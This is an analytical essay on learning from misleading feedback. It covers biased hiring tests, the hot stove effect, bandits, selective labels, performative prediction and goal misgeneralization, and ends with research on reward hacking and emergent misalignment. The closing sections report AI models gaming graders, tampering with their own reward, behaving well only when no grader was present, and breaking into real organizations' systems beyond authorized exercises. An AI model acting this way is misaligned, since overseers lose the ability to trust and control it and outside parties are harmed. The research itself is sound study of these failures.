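Labeling 50 orders from Boston exposes the restaurant chain's problem, because the program makes visible mistakes there. The same check would not have exposed the error of the New York physician who diagnosed typhoid by feeling tongues. A colleague could have set aside a random half of his past diagnoses, or waited to see what happened to the next 50 patients he picked out, and would have found that those patients fell ill too, because he examined them with unwashed hands. As long as he kept to his routine, his accuracy would not have dropped between L and T.

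He was wrong about what caused the illness. When he examined a patient in his usual way, the true explanation and his own led to the same forecast. The two explanations led to different forecasts only for things he never did, such as washing his hands first or judging the tongue by eye. L contained no such cases, and a longer career would not have added any.

He may have missed a clue in the patients he declared free of typhoid. Hogarth and colleagues recount only his pessimistic forecasts, but if he also felt these patients' tongues, he presumably infected some of them too. Comparing how often the two groups fell ill would have suggested that the look of the tongue mattered little.

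### A useless test with a good record

In 1978 Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analyzed how people become confident in poor judgment while getting good results. They restated the argument in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). They consider tasks in which someone makes a judgment, acts on it, and then uses the outcome to evaluate the judgment. One difficulty is that people rarely see what would have happened if they had acted differently, as with the rejected applicants in case C.

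The success of the people an employer does hire depends on more than the employer's judgment. It also depends on the base rate (the share of applicants who would succeed anyway), the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired), and possibly a treatment effect, in which being hired changes how well a person does. Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model that combines these factors with the validity of the judgment, and found that people can acquire and keep too much confidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

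Suppose a company gives 1,000 applicants a test that doesn't predict success in the job. Half of the applicants would succeed without help, whatever their scores. The company hires 200 high scorers and gives each of them a mentor, which raises their success rate to 80 percent. The manager sees 160 successes and 40 failures and decides that the test works. Hiring 200 applicants at random and mentoring them would have produced the same record. Of the 800 people the company turned away, 400 would have succeeded without a mentor and 640 with one, but the manager never sees how they would have done.

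Two other explanations fit this record equally well. The test might be valid, like the one described earlier that 80 percent of good workers and 20 percent of poor workers pass. If half of the applicants are good, 200 of those who pass will produce 160 successes even if the mentors are no help at all. Or the job might be easy, so that 80 percent of applicants would succeed with or without a mentor and whatever their scores. The explanations differ in the success rates they imply for people the manager has never observed:

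| Explanation | High scorers with mentors | High scorers without | Low scorers with mentors | Low scorers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless test, helpful mentors | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Valid test, unhelpful mentors | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Useless test, easy job | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The manager's records contain only the first column of figures, where all three rows agree. To find out whether the test works, the company should hire some low scorers and give them mentors too. Out of 50, about 40 will succeed if the test is useless, compared with about 10 if it is valid and the mentors make no difference. Taking mentors away from some high scorers would be less informative. A fall in their success rate from 80 to 50 percent would show that the mentors help, but the test could still have some value, because low scorers without mentors might do even worse.

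The selection ratio matters if the test is valid. A company that needs 800 of the 1,000 applicants has to hire all 500 who pass and 300 of those who fail. Without mentors, it can expect 400 successes from the first group and 60 from the second, a success rate of 57.5 percent. Its valid test would have a worse record than the useless test at the company with mentors.

Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, and they tip well, as he predicted. He could test whether he has any insight by giving poor service to some of the customers he expects to tip well and good service to some of the others. Unlike the manager, he already sees what everyone tips, so he only has to change whom he serves well.

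The experiment can cause losses, though, and their size depends on whether the judgment being tested is good. If the waiter's judgment is good, he'll lose tips by acting against it. Similarly, a company that replaces 50 high scorers with 50 low scorers loses about 30 successful workers if the test is valid and the mentors don't help, and none if the test is useless. A manager who trusts the test will therefore expect to lose many successful workers by running the experiment. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people can understand the problem and still choose not to learn.

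In much of social life, our own actions shape the feedback we get. Hogarth gives the example of smiling at an acquaintance, getting a smile back, and feeling that the person likes you. If you hadn't smiled, the acquaintance might not have either, and you would have thought the same person less friendly.

### The hot stove effect

People's actions also determine how much they learn about each option. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called one consequence the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on a stove again, hot or cold. Someone who has bad luck with an option underestimates it and then avoids it, so they get no new results that could correct the estimate. A person who overrates an option after good luck keeps choosing it, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate down, so the errors that last are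 mostly underestimates.

The effect also occurs when the learner samples an option less after poor results without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes an option whose payoffs follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2, and the next ten will average about 0, so the final average is about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single further payoff leaves a final average of about −2/3, or −0.67. Good and bad starts of this size are equally likely, but the final average is about four times as far from the true average of 0 after a bad start.

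Averaged over all possible starts, the learner's final estimate is −0.14, and about 59 percent of learners end up with a negative estimate. If learners gave up altogether after a bad start, the average would be −0.24. Every payoff is genuine and the learner simply averages them, so no one has made an ordinary reasoning error.

Denrell proves that the average is biased downward for any distribution of payoffs, provided that the learner takes more samples after a better start. With enough samples the bias disappears. Learners who apply Bayes' rule perfectly, and so allow for how little data they have, are right on average, but under bell-curve assumptions more than half of them still end up with an estimate that is too low. (A smaller number of larger overestimates balances them out.)

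The bias grows with the spread of the payoffs. With a standard deviation of 5, the average estimate in the same example is −0.71. Someone choosing between a steady option and a variable one with the same average will therefore tend to underrate the variable one, and can look risk-averse just from following results. Denrell and March found that learning is biased against both risky and new alternatives for this reason. Learning more slowly or less precisely reduces the bias, but it also means staying longer with bad options.

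Experiments with people give mixed support. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents. Participants first saw 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, which tends to create a false impression that the bags differ, and then chose for themselves. The false impression did not last when draws could only win points or leave the score unchanged. When draws could only lose points or leave the score unchanged, participants' choices and their estimates of what the bags contained showed signs that it persisted. Because the impression came from uneven exposure rather than a run of bad luck, the experiment tests whether selective experience preserves an error, and tests the hot stove effect only indirectly.

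The effect has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and receives numerical rewards. The simplest reinforcement learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees only the reward from that arm. A greedy agent always picks the arm with the best average reward so far.

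*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the classic failure. Suppose option A pays 1 with 70 percent probability and option B pays 1 with 50 percent probability, and both pay 0 otherwise. The agent tries each option once. There is a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent chance that A pays 0 and B pays 1. A's average is then 0, while B's average will stay above 0 because B has paid once. Because the agent chooses the option with the higher average, it picks B forever and loses an average of 0.2 per round compared with A, or about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

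The problem can persist even when many users share their experiences and each has some reason to experiment. Banihashem and colleagues modeled a series of users who each make a few choices, incur a small penalty for each, and can see all earlier results. These users may try an unfamiliar option early on for their own later benefit. There is still always some chance that the group permanently abandons the better option after a limited number of tries, and the expected loss keeps growing in proportion to time. Greedy learning can succeed in other settings, for example where an agent faces situations varied enough that it tries every option without intending to.

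A greedy agent can also end up in the physician's position. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyzes problems where the reward from one option carries information about the others, and shows that an agent can settle permanently on a "decoy". After misleading early results, the agent adopts a false model of the options in which the decoy is the best. The model is correct about the decoy's reward, so every later reward is consistent with it.

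Standard bandit algorithms avoid getting permanently stuck by giving rarely tried options a bonus, but their data remain biased. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) calculated the bias for UCB1, a well-known algorithm of this type. For every option except a single best one, the downward bias relative to ordinary sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(log *T*), where *T* is the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million therefore removes less than a third of this relative bias.

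Such estimates can also be too high. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that picking the option with the highest average at the end pushes its estimate upward, because a high average is partly good luck. The net bias can then be in either direction.

### Selective labels

Machine-learning researchers use the term selective labels for data in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalized the problem in 2017, with bail as their main example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains how it arises when courts want a model that predicts whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. When a judge detains someone before trial, that outcome can't be observed, so the records lack it for the people judges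 considered most dangerous.

Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants. Outcomes are available for the 90 whom the lenient judge released, so a researcher can have a model choose ten of them it would have detained, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, and it provides no information about defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

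The judge may also have information that the model lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then determine only a range for how well a model would perform, unless the researcher adds further assumptions. In medicine, such missing information can even reverse what a model learns.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to find acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms show up clearly on an ECG, but unstable angina can occur with a normal one. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an invasive test and decide whom to test partly from symptoms and blood results that the models do not receive.

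A hypothetical example shows how the reversal works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with normal ECGs have a form of the disease that ECGs can't detect. Doctors test 90 of those 100 because of their symptoms, and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of the tested patients are ill. Now suppose that among 1,000 patients with abnormal ECGs, 100 have the undetectable form and 200 have a visible one. Doctors are worried about all of them and test 90 percent of the ill and the healthy alike, so 270 of the 900 tested patients, or 30 percent, are ill.

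A model trained on correct diagnoses of the tested patients will learn that, among them, a normal ECG goes with a higher risk than an abnormal one. This pattern will also hold in held-out tested patients. But among the untested, 10 out of 820 patients with normal ECGs are ill, or about 1 percent, compared with 30 out of 100 with abnormal ECGs. The same thing happens in hiring when a company takes on low scorers who have something else to recommend them.

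Schubert and colleagues found signs of this in emergency-department records. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three models trained on tested patients scored 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 on untested ones.

Some of the fall could be due to the different outcomes used in those two sets of figures. For tested patients the outcome was a procedure to restore blood flow, while for untested patients it was a major cardiac event within 30 days, which can have other causes. A second comparison is more convincing because it uses the same patients and varies only the diagnosis that a model learned to predict. Models trained on forms of the disease that ECGs can detect scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable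 angina scored 0.310, which means it tended to rank higher-risk patients below the others.

In that study, doctors decided whose outcomes became visible. When a model makes that decision and then learns from the outcomes, its errors can reinforce themselves. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) constructed an extreme case in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Ninety percent of a bank's applicants are type A and 10 percent are type B, and all of them would repay a loan. The bank's model has a single adjustable number, which raises the estimated chance of repayment for type B and lowers it equally for type A. The bank lends to anyone whose estimate is at least 50 percent.

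If the number starts slightly above zero, the bank lends only to type B. These borrowers all repay, so retraining on their loans pushes the number as high as it can go, and the estimate for type A falls toward zero. If the bank could see every outcome, the same training procedure would set the number to zero and the bank would lend to everyone. The model is far too simple for real lending, but it shows how a bank can turn away nine good customers out of ten without ever making a bad loan.

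### Predictions that change what they predict

The applicants in that example would behave the same way whatever the bank predicted. Often they would not. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework, performative prediction, for models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. Valdrighi and colleagues restate its definitions. Let θ stand for a model and *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people use it. Then:

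- θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on *D*(θ).
- θ is performatively optimal if its average loss on *D*(θ) is at least as low as any other model's average loss on the distribution that the other model would produce.

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, while an optimal model is the best one when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

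Suppose a bank estimates the probability θ that a group of borrowers will default. A higher estimate leads to a higher interest rate, which makes the loans harder to repay. Suppose the actual default rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.6θ. If the bank starts with an estimate of 50 percent, 40 percent of borrowers default. It retrains on those results and predicts 40 percent, and then 34 percent default. Further rounds bring the estimate down toward 25 percent, which is the stable model's prediction because an estimate of 25 percent leads to a default rate of exactly 25 percent.

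Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles down in this way if the population does not react too strongly to a change in the model. More precisely, the condition is εβ/γ < 1, where ε measures how far the distribution moves when the model changes, β measures how sensitive the training signal is to changes in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. In the example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ cancel and the ratio is 0.6, so each round removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to the stable point.

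The stable estimate matches the actual default rate, but it does not minimize the average squared error. Its error is 0.1875, because it is hard to tell which quarter of the borrowers will default. If the bank predicted that nobody would default, only 10 percent would, and the error would be 0.10. That prediction is optimal even though it underestimates the risk, because it makes borrowers more predictable.

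A performatively optimal model can be bad for borrowers. If the default rate were instead 0.1 + 0.85θ, predicting that nobody will default would still give an error of 0.10. Predicting that everyone will default would raise the default rate to 95 percent, for an error of only 0.05, so this would be the performatively optimal model. The physician also passes both tests. If we score him on the patients he picked out, he has zero error on cases he produced himself, and no other method could do better.

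Medical models can do harm in a similar way. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues described the problem in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). Imagine 100 cancer patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones, all treated with radiotherapy. After a year, 80 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group are alive, and a model learns to predict survival rates of 80 and 40 percent. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to new patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50 percent, to spare them the burden of treatment. Without radiotherapy, only 20 out of 100 patients with fast-growing tumors survive.

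The decision has led to 20 more deaths, but the model's AUROC has risen from 0.71 to 0.80 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for the fast group and only 20 percent survived. But if the hospital then retrains the model, it will predict 20 percent, the doctors will keep withholding treatment, and the new prediction will come true.

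A model can also score worse because its use helped patients. If the hospital had used the same predictions to give the fast group a stronger treatment, and 80 out of 100 in that group had survived, the model's AUROC would have fallen to 0.50 even though 40 more patients would have lived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. If its predicted survival rates are still right for each group, the decisions based on them have not changed those rates.

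Judging whether a treatment decision did harm requires knowing what would have happened under a different decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies this problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It applies the usual measures of accuracy to patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses about how the others would have fared. These guesses are imperfect, and doctors whose experience comes from the same treatment decisions may share the bias that the study is meant to avoid.

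### Does "distribution shift" cover these cases?

Some researchers already use the term broadly. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, count changes of policy, such as a new rule for whom to treat, as a form of dataset shift, another name for distribution shift. They note that deploying a model can change practice and create a feedback loop. If we let the distribution in T depend on the model, as *D*(θ) does, the term fits several of the cases above. The bank that starts with an estimate of 50 percent faces a new distribution after each round of retraining. For the ECG models, the move from tested to untested patients is a concept shift, and the distribution doesn't even need to depend on the model.

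Once a model is stable, however, the distribution no longer shifts. When its estimate is 25 percent, the bank trains on the same distribution it later encounters. The same is true of the physician, the manager with the mentors, and the hospital that has retrained its model. To describe their errors as distribution shift, we would have to compare *D*(θ) with *D*(θ′), where θ′ is a practice they have not tried. Hogarth and colleagues' scheme requires the same kind of comparison, since self-fulfilling prophecies count as a partial overlap (case E) only if T includes people who do not get the special treatment.

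This comparison is mathematically possible, but the usual tools, such as importance weights, start from inputs in T. More inputs wouldn't help the manager, because the applicants and their scores would be the same whether or not the company gave them mentors. The manager needs outcomes under a different policy, which the company can get only by hiring or treating people differently, or by finding another company that already does.

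The term "distribution shift" also leaves out harm. A shift matters in machine learning because it increases the loss, and in these examples the loss measures only prediction errors. The hospital could know every distribution involved and still consider its model a success, unless it also counted deaths. It seems best to use "distribution shift" for selective labels and for models being retrained, and to describe the physician's problem as feedback that is accurate about outcomes but misleading about their causes.

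## Is goal misgeneralization a case of wicked learning?

The New York physician's results misled him about their cause, but a learner can also go wrong when its feedback is accurate. Programmers may reward an agent only for the result they want, yet when conditions change, the agent uses its skills to pursue something else. Machine-learning researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the first experimental examples. By their definition, the goal of an agent trained on a reward *R* has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, *R*′. To decide whether behavior looks goal-directed, they compare how probable it is for a goal-seeking agent and for a program that optimizes nothing. In a small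 test world, this method gave a 99.99 percent probability of goal-directedness to an agent that headed for where its goal used to be, and about 7 percent to one that got stuck. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how little reward counts as low.

Shah, Varma and colleagues introduced the name in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and Langosco and colleagues adopted it for the 2022 version of their paper. Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any kind of machine learning. They require that the training feedback was correct and that the model is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. A model counts as having a goal if it performs some task well without further tuning, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal.

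One example of goal misgeneralization is an agent in a three-dimensional world that must visit colored spheres in a certain order. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck, which is a failure of capability. If they replace the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully follows that bot around obstacles and collects repeated penalties. Its competence made the result worse, since an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

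### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program can generate a practically unlimited number of levels.

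Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level. The agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

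An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a high score alone doesn't show that it was seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent ran straight past the coin without trying to get it, so the small difference may be due only to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

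Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it and ran to the end, and moving it in more levels reduced this further.

Surprisingly few levels were enough. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 40 percent of the levels where its position is random. In 100,000 training levels, 2,000 would have a randomly placed coin, and the agent would miss about 800 of them. Leaving deaths aside, its average reward would be 9.92 points instead of 10. That difference of less than 1 percent was apparently enough for the agents to learn to go for the coin.

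In a less encouraging maze experiment from the same paper, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent got better at mazes with the cheese in any position, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A somewhat larger region around the corner still left out most of the maze, whereas the 2 percent of CoinRun levels had coins all over the level and so covered the support of T, which mattered for importance weighting.

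### Two rewards that training cannot tell apart

Let *R* pay 10 points for touching the coin and *R*′ pay 10 points for reaching the end of the level. In the original training levels the coin is at the end, so any run through a level earns the same under both:

*R*(run) = *R*′(run) for every run in L

The training procedure uses only the runs and their rewards, so if the programmers had used *R*′ from the start, every reward and every adjustment to the agent's parameters would have been the same. *R* and *R*′ would also agree on a million more training levels. They differ in T, where a run that passes the coin and finishes at the wall earns nothing under *R* and 10 points under *R*′.

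*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) gives a more general condition. Training is ambiguous between two rewards, *R* and *R*′, if the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal under both in every training distribution. Suppose training is ambiguous in this way, the training procedure may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and somewhere outside training every policy that is optimal under *R*′ does very poorly under *R*. The paper proves that the procedure may then produce an agent whose goal misgeneralizes, because an agent that maximizes *R*′ everywhere is also optimal in training.

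Under the feedback definition, the CoinRun training levels are about as kind as an environment can be, because the reward is immediate, plentiful and never wrong. Under the match definition, they are wicked once the coin moves, because L is then a subset of T that leaves out most of the coin's possible positions. The waiter's restaurant in Georgia was also kind under the first definition and wicked under the second, but there the right response to an order changed between L and T. In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points in both settings, so the lesson the programmers intended would have remained true, but L gave the agent no reason to learn it instead of another.

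The proof shows that an agent can learn a wrong goal, but not which goal it will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor goals that are simpler or that offer more frequent signs of progress. They trained one agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, following color over shape, although the training reward favored neither. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict such choices from an agent's training history, by training agents to pursue one object, or two in succession, and then having them choose between two objects.

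Agents may also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce. When the researchers reversed this, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless. Language models can show a milder form of this. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent in a grid world handled keys perfectly when it needed one to open a door, but that goal-like objects with no use in the task also influenced its route. The paper suggests that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress.

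Goal misgeneralization can occur without an exact tie between two rewards. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could also collect shields for protection. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of them, so collecting shields was usually wise. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had contained the information it needed, since apples earned points and shields never did, but an agent that always preferred shields could still do well in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced some time without monsters and did not have this problem.

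The learning setting can be as small as a single prompt. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer asks a user for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model output a question about the value of 6 before giving the answer. The examples were all correct, but each included a question.

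### When the reward itself is wrong

In reward misspecification, the training feedback rewards something other than what the programmers intended. Researchers study the consequences as reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what was wanted. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a substitute reward hackable if it ranks a worse policy above a better one, as judged by the true reward.

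Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how the agent's behavior in the new conditions scores on the training reward. The agent scores well despite doing the wrong thing if the reward was misspecified, and poorly if its goal has misgeneralized.

CoinRun shows how hard it can be to distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward. If the programmers had carelessly written a reward for reaching the wall instead of the coin, they would have trained exactly the same agent, and it would have run past the same coins. But by Langosco and colleagues' test, the fault would then have been in the reward. No one could tell from the training record which reward the programmers had written, because the two differ only in levels that the agent never played during training.

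Other misspecified rewards leave evidence in L. If an automatic grader accepts a program that cheats, someone who reads the training record can find the cheat and repair the grader. In CoinRun, a reader would find only correct rewards, so the remedy is to add different levels to the training set. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a developer can specify a goal imperfectly and the model can then also generalize badly from it.

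### False beliefs and wrong goals

Hogarth's misled experts have false beliefs. The waiter in Boston still wants to bring people the drink they asked for, so he can stop asking his question after a few customers look puzzled. But better information about the coin would not change the behavior of an agent that is heading for the end of the level. One possible test is therefore to give the learner the information it lacked and see whether its behavior changes.

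The agent that followed the bad guide seems to fail this test. It could observe its past reward, so it received a sign of its mistake at every wrong sphere, and it kept following the guide. But it had trained only with an expert and may never have learned what a penalty implied about its guide. We could equally say that it assumed its guide was always right. Shah and colleagues define goals by behavior, so their definition doesn't separate these descriptions, and for simple agents there may be no fact that separates them.

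The CoinRun agents provide slightly more evidence, because each had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which forecast how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's forecasts to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic forecast far more reward near the end of the level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. When the coin has been moved, that forecast is false, which makes it the closest thing in the experiment to a misled expert's belief.

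If the actor had been following this forecast, it would have stopped at the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Its behavior therefore did not follow from its false forecast. The parallel with the waiter fails here, because his question makes sense once we know what he believes about the word "coke".

People can acquire unintended goals too. Langosco and colleagues mention that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but that people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. But the learner in this example is a population over many generations, not an individual who received accurate feedback about descendants and drew the wrong lesson from it.

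A professional who has learned to satisfy examiners is a better case. A trainee auditor whose examiners mark every paper correctly might come to aim at the right answer or at the answer an examiner would accept, and would get the same marks either way. The two aims lead to different behavior years later, when the auditor reviews accounts with a flaw that the examiners would have missed. An auditor who aims at approval may recognize the flaw and still leave it out of the report. This auditor has no false belief about the accounts, and the training was kind by the feedback definition.

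Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for machines. They consider a model that is rewarded for answers that seem right to an evaluator, such as a model that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty from an engineer's labels. Even if all the training labels are right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and it will then approve code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect. If the engineer's labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, any agent that is optimal under that feedback will reproduce the engineer's judgment. The second case is misspecification, whereas correct labels create only a risk of misgeneralization. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that bases its behavior on what it predicts its grader will reward.

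The auditor example makes wrong goals look more like false beliefs, though differences remain. Correct feedback could leave a person, as well as a machine, with an aim that nobody intended. But people already have desires when they start training, and the examinations may only have rewarded the auditor's existing desire for approval. A CoinRun agent starts out behaving randomly and has no goal until the reward shapes one. Hogarth and colleagues' theory also doesn't cover a learner that understands its situation correctly but wants the wrong thing, because it is about what people infer from experience. Counting such cases as wicked learning means extending the theory from beliefs to goals.

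### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Language models are more like people in this respect, because most of their training comes before the training that developers use to shape their behavior. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a small set of examples of insecure code. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* recounts that, in conversations unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that humans should be enslaved. This is called emergent misalignment.

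Emergent misalignment resembles CoinRun in that two goals, "write insecure code" and "do harm", lead to the same output on every training example but differ elsewhere. But the model learned from bad examples, rather than learning the wrong goal from feedback that rewarded good conduct. Emergent misalignment is better described as bad behavior that the model learned from its training data and generalized much further than the data required.

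Researchers disagree about why the misalignment spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews several explanations. Betley and colleagues suggested that the models had learned a malicious persona from the code, and others have since found internal activity patterns that correspond to such a persona and shift during fine-tuning. Another group argued that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misbehavior confined to one task, which would fit Langosco and colleagues' expectation that training favors simpler goals. The review objects that these explanations depend on complicated, subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal states.

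In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So for a language model, L has to include the earlier training as well as the new examples.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the usual measure of emergent misalignment does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. Goal misgeneralization requires that the model remain capable, so this measure can't show whether a given model is an example. The paper also reports that the measured amount of emergent misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with different judges or thresholds.

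In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported strong and consistent emergent misalignment from reward hacking. They used coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, along with fine-tuning on synthetic documents. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a contrary result from reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to exploit flawed tasks and sometimes found new exploits elsewhere, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. The synthetic documents are one obvious difference between the studies, but there may be others.

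In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. In later simulations, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks to get the answers to its task, which it had never done before this training, and tampered with its own reward. The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no opportunity to earn reward by misbehaving.

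The flawed environments were misspecified because they rewarded cheating. But the model learned well beyond the particular cheats, and its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This resembles the auditor's case, except that the examiners were worse. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for a series of real incidents in 2026. Their comparison with the earlier version of the model supports this, although that version had also received less training of every kind.

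### Real systems mistaken for simulations

Anthropic examined four of those incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). All four took place in security exercises in which the company's Claude models had to find a piece of secret information in a simulated network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, and two of the models repeatedly described those systems as simulated.

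This looks at first like ordinary wicked learning. Many of the models' training environments were simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may have biased the models toward assuming a simulation whenever they were unsure. Suppose, for illustration, that 999 of every 1,000 training tasks are simulated, and that a certain sign is 20 times as common in real systems as in simulated ones. A learner that sees the sign and reasons perfectly from its training will put the chance that the system is real at about 2 percent. If half the tasks in T involve real systems, the correct figure is about 95 percent. Every lesson in L was accurate, and the error is a case of label shift.

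In July Anthropic gave a similar explanation, that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were part of the exercise. By September it had decided that this explanation relied too much on what the models had written. The clearest reason was the behavior of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it the same pieces of evidence without the preceding record, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. All the copies had the same training, so training bias alone can't explain the difference. Something in the record must have contributed, perhaps the false statement about internet access or the pull of an unfinished task.

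To distinguish false beliefs from wrong goals, Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with changed evidence. Clearer signs that the system was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it engaged with the real system about 69 percent of the time, and 67 percent of the time when a record showed that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had hardly ever raised the question of permission itself, but it resembles the waiter in Boston because the missing information was enough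 to change its behavior.

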